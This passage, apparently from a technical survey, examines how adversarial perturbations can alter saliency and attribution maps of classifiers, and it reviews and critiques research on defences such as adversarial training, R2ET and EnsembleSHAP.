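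Even random noise of the same size left the two maps sharing less than 30% of their 1,000 most salient pixels. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because counting shared pixels penalises a map for shifting by a pixel or two within the same object, as Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*. When they also counted pixels next to a salient one, the overlap after an attack on integrated gradients rose from about 40% to over 90% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Some of that rise would occur by chance, because the three-by-three squares around 100 pixels can cover much of a 784-pixel image. The objection also doesn't apply when a map moves from one object to another, such as from a truck to a cloud.

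### Curvature

How far a small step $\delta$ can move a gradient map depends on the curvature of the score $S$:

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\;\approx\;H\delta$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, gives how fast the gradient for each pixel changes as each other pixel changes. In a linear network, $S=w^\top x$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere and $H$ is zero, so no attack can alter the map. The prediction may still be easy to attack, as in the classifier with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones. A perfectly stable explanation therefore doesn't imply a stable prediction.

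The reverse can also fail. Take a classifier that answers "yes" when this score is positive:

$$S(x)=5+x_1+x_2+10\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)$$

At the input $(0.01,-0.01)$ the gradient is $(1.2,\,0.8)$, so the first feature is more salient. At $(-0.01,\,0.01)$ the gradient is $(0.8,\,1.2)$, so the second feature is more salient. The score is 5.002 at both points and never falls below 4.95, so no attack can change the label. The ranking of the features changes because the curvature is 20 in each direction, so a step of 0.02 in each feature changes each component of the gradient by 0.4.

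An attacker who wants to change the label follows the gradient, whereas one who wants to change the map follows the direction in which $H$ has the largest effect. Ghorbani and colleagues first compare these directions in a model with a single unit, $S=g(w^\top x)$, where both attacks change the input in the direction $\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The gradient of this model is always a multiple of $w$, so the map never changes once the scores are scaled to add up to 1, as theirs are. They describe it as the simplest model whose explanation an attacker can disturb, but an attacker needs at least two units whose influence can shift relative to each other.

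Their two-layer example does have this property. If the hidden units' weight vectors are at right angles, the step that changes the gradient most is in the direction of one unit's weights, while the gradient combines the weights of all the units. With 100 units that contribute equally, the cosine between the two directions is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured the angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe the two directions as roughly perpendicular. Two random directions among CIFAR-10 images are also nearly perpendicular, so this is weaker evidence of independence than it may seem. But the large angle means that an attacker can disturb the map efficiently without moving toward the decision boundary.

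### Whether robust training steadies the map

There are good reasons to expect adversarial training to help. It tends to make gradients change more slowly, and in one-layer networks it is equivalent to training for a kind of stable attribution. Early results agreed. In *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020), adversarial training raised the overlap between the top features before and after an attack on all three of the small image collections for which figures are given here:

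| Collection | Overlap, standard training | Overlap, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | 46% |
| B | 54% | 69% |
| C | 38% | 81% |

Training that directly targeted the attributions worked even better. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) introduced this approach as a defence against Ghorbani's attacks, with a small drop in clean accuracy. The method in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* raised the overlap to 82% on A and 77% on B. Its explanations were more stable than those from adversarial training, but its predictions were slightly less stable, with accuracy under ordinary attacks about one percentage point lower.

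Kamath and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks had more robust attributions on smaller datasets but not on larger ones. Their ImageNet comparison used random noise instead of an attack designed to change the attribution map, so it doesn't show what would happen in the worst case. Still, robust predictions don't automatically bring more robust attributions, since the benefit was limited to small datasets.

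Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tried to vary one kind of robustness while holding the other fixed. They added a term to adversarial training,

$$L(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\|I(x+\zeta)-I(x)\|_2^2$$

where $\zeta$ is random noise. A positive $\lambda$ penalises maps that change under noise, and a negative one rewards them. To measure the robustness of explanations, they had an attacker try to make one image's map look like another's, and recorded the squared distance between the two maps before and after the attack. They take a larger final distance to mean a more robust explanation. The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with distances in units of $10^{-7}$. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

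| Training | Accuracy under attack | Distance before | Distance after | Share of distance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| Adversarial | 35.11% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59% |
| Adversarial, positive λ | 35.25% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% |
| Adversarial, negative λ | 34.86% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60% |

The final distance varied sixfold among the three adversarially trained networks, but their accuracy under attack barely changed. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not inherently linked. When they varied only the strength of ordinary robust training, however, the two rose together, with accuracy under attack increasing from 0% to 34.87% and the final distance from 6.2 to 11.6.

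The distance is a questionable measure of stability. A network that produced the same map for every image would have a distance of zero, the worst possible result, even though no attack could change its map. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the network towards constant maps, so the small distances in that row may mean that the maps had become alike rather than easy to change. The attack removed a similar share of the distance for all three networks. Accuracy didn't stay fixed on every dataset either. On Fashion-MNIST, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 67.10% to 56.51% under attack with a positive $\lambda$. On the same dataset, the small network's accuracy after adversarial training was higher under attack than on clean images, which suggests a fault in the test. The experiment suggests that the two kinds of robustness aren't tightly linked, but it doesn't show which of these networks had the most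 stable explanations.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (July 2026), Rajhans and Khawarey extended their work on security classifiers to models built from decision trees. One of their attacks, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and watching the output. The output of XGBoost, a widely used tree model, is constant between its splitting points, so the estimate is usually zero and the attack amounts to random noise. On phishing data, the model's accuracy averaged over all attack budgets was 0.980, compared with 0.981 without an attack. The same changes still shifted the model's SHAP attributions.

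An analyst who relies on those attributions could be misled by an attack that never changes a label. But the labels stayed the same because the attack was weak. A different attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, reduced the same model's average accuracy to 0.362. The study therefore doesn't provide an example of a robust model with unstable explanations. Its stability index is also hard to interpret, because it divides the shift in attributions at each budget by the shift at the largest budget. If the shift grows in proportion to the budget, the index is 0.5 whether the attributions move a little or a lot. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that the index describes how the shift grows with the budget, not how large it is.

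### Blaming the method or the network

When a map changes, the attribution method may be unreliable, or it may accurately describe a network that behaves differently at the new input. Ghorbani and colleagues take the second view of their results, arguing that the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both images and that the maps differ because the network is fragile.

Kiourti and colleagues argue that the usual tests ignore this distinction by treating two inputs as similar if their pixels are close, even if the network gives them very different scores. That can't be a fair test of integrated gradients, because completeness requires the attributions to fall by 5 in total if the score falls by 5. Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare attributions only between inputs that are close and whose scores for the predicted class differ by no more than a set amount. They use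 a generative network to produce these inputs, then average the distance between the attributions.

To test the new measure, Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a poor network on each of three image datasets. An older measure of stability ranked the attribution methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, for instance, integrated gradients came last for the good network and fourth for the poor one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, and they take this as evidence that it assesses the method independently of the network.

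The methods could rank in a consistent order across networks simply because some produce smaller numbers than others. The measure uses plain distances between attributions, so halving every score that a method gives would make the method look twice as stable. The generator's loss, as the paper states it, also reverses the definition by penalising images whose score has fallen by less than the set amount instead of those whose score has fallen by more. The argument for comparing inputs with similar scores is sound, but the experiments are less convincing.

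One of their results is a reason not to treat stability as a goal in itself. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful, measured by whether removing pixels changed the score as much as their attributions implied. This is probably because its map describes a smoothed version of the network.

It may not be possible to call a network's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. *Position* (2026) compared architectures on 2,430 test images of lung disease. InceptionV3 had the most stable maps under one class activation method, with an overlap of 0.777, but its result was 17.3% worse under another. DenseNet's result changed by only 1.3%. Switching attribution methods could therefore reverse a ranking of networks by the stability of their explanations.

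### Protecting the order of the top features

People usually read only the top of an explanation, so Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, set out to protect the order of the features instead of the whole map. A feature $i$ stays ahead of a feature $j$ as long as the gap between their gradients, $h_{ij}=I_i-I_j$, stays positive. An attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ can close the gap by roughly

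$$\epsilon\,\|H_i-H_j\|_2$$

where $H_i$ is the row of the Hessian for feature $i$. In the two-feature example, the gap is 0.4 and the norm is 28.3, so the order can change once the budget exceeds 0.014. Doubling the gap or halving the curvature would double that budget. Their training method, R2ET, does both, by minimising

$$L-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\,\sum_{j>k}h_{ij}+\lambda_2\|H\|_2$$

The first sum runs over the $k$ most salient features and the second over all the others. The table gives the percentage of top features that stayed at the top when an attack targeted the ranking, where "top" means the top 8 for the three tabular datasets and the top 50 for the other datasets.

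| Data | No defence | Lower curvature only | Wider gaps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (table) | 87.6 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank (table) | 83.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS (table) | 84.2 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST (images) | 59.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 66.5 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ADHD (graphs) | 45.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| BP (graphs) | 69.4 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

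Chen, Guo and colleagues argue that lowering curvature isn't enough. On the tabular datasets it did slightly worse than doing nothing, but on CIFAR-10 it accounted for the whole improvement. Combining the two methods was best on only three of the seven datasets compared.

The word "provable" in the paper's title refers to a lower bound on the average gap along the line from the original input to the attacked one. This average can be positive even when the order has changed at the attacked input. In the two-feature example, a step of 0.02 in the worst direction takes the gap from 0.4 to about −0.17, but the average gap along the way is still about 0.12. Training also stabilises whichever features rank highest, and the loss does not require these features to protect the prediction.

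### A guarantee about the features an attacker changed

Ghorbani's attack changes the explanation but keeps the label. An attacker may instead want to change the label and hide which features caused the change. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, prove a limit on how well an attacker can hide those features from the explanation.

Their result applies to a classifier that votes. It draws many random subsets of $k$ features from the $d$ features of an input, masks the rest, asks a base model to label each subset, and returns the most common label. The importance of feature $i$ for the winning label $\hat y$ is

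$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(\text{a subset gets the label } \hat y \;\big|\; \text{it contains feature } i\big)$$

The classifier has already collected these votes, so the explanation takes almost no extra computation. The scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote. Wang and Jia also prove that the scores rank features in the same order as Shapley values for the ensemble, the quantities that SHAP estimates.

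The guarantee works because an attacker can change a subset's vote only by changing a feature in it. For example, a review of ten words has 45 subsets of two words, and each word is in nine of them. If 31 subsets vote "positive" and 14 vote "negative", an attacker who replaces one word can change the prediction only by turning all nine subsets that contain it, which makes the vote 23 to 22 for "negative". Every subset with that word now votes for the winning label, so no other word can have a higher score. The other words average about four out of nine.

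If the original vote had been 27 to 18, changing the votes of five subsets would have been enough to change the label, and the replaced word might not have stood out. The theorem therefore depends on the original margin and on how strongly the other features already supported the new label. It uses both to calculate the smallest number of altered features that must appear among the $e$ most important ones, which is zero for some inputs.

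The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The classifier is a majority vote over random feature subsets, not an ordinary network.
- The attacker changes at most $T$ features, though each can change by any amount. An attack that changes every pixel slightly is outside the theorem.
- The attack changes the predicted label. If the label stays the same, as in Ghorbani's attack, the theorem doesn't apply.
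- Because the classifier samples subsets instead of trying them all, the bounds hold only with a chosen confidence, 99% in the main tests.

Wang and Jia calculated the guaranteed detection rate for three text classification datasets. It rose when the explanation listed more words and fell when the attacker could change more of them. They also ran real attacks. On film reviews that an attack had altered, deleting the 10% of words that their method scored highest changed the label 98% of the time, compared with 84.5% for Shapley values computed on the base model. When an attack had planted trigger words, listing five words per review found 89% of the planted words, compared with 49% for Shapley values.

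For this kind of classifier, at least some of the features that overturn a prediction can be guaranteed to appear in the explanation of the new prediction, though they may not have been salient before. In the review example, all nine subsets containing the replaced word voted "positive" before the attack, but a trigger word has no importance until an attacker inserts it.
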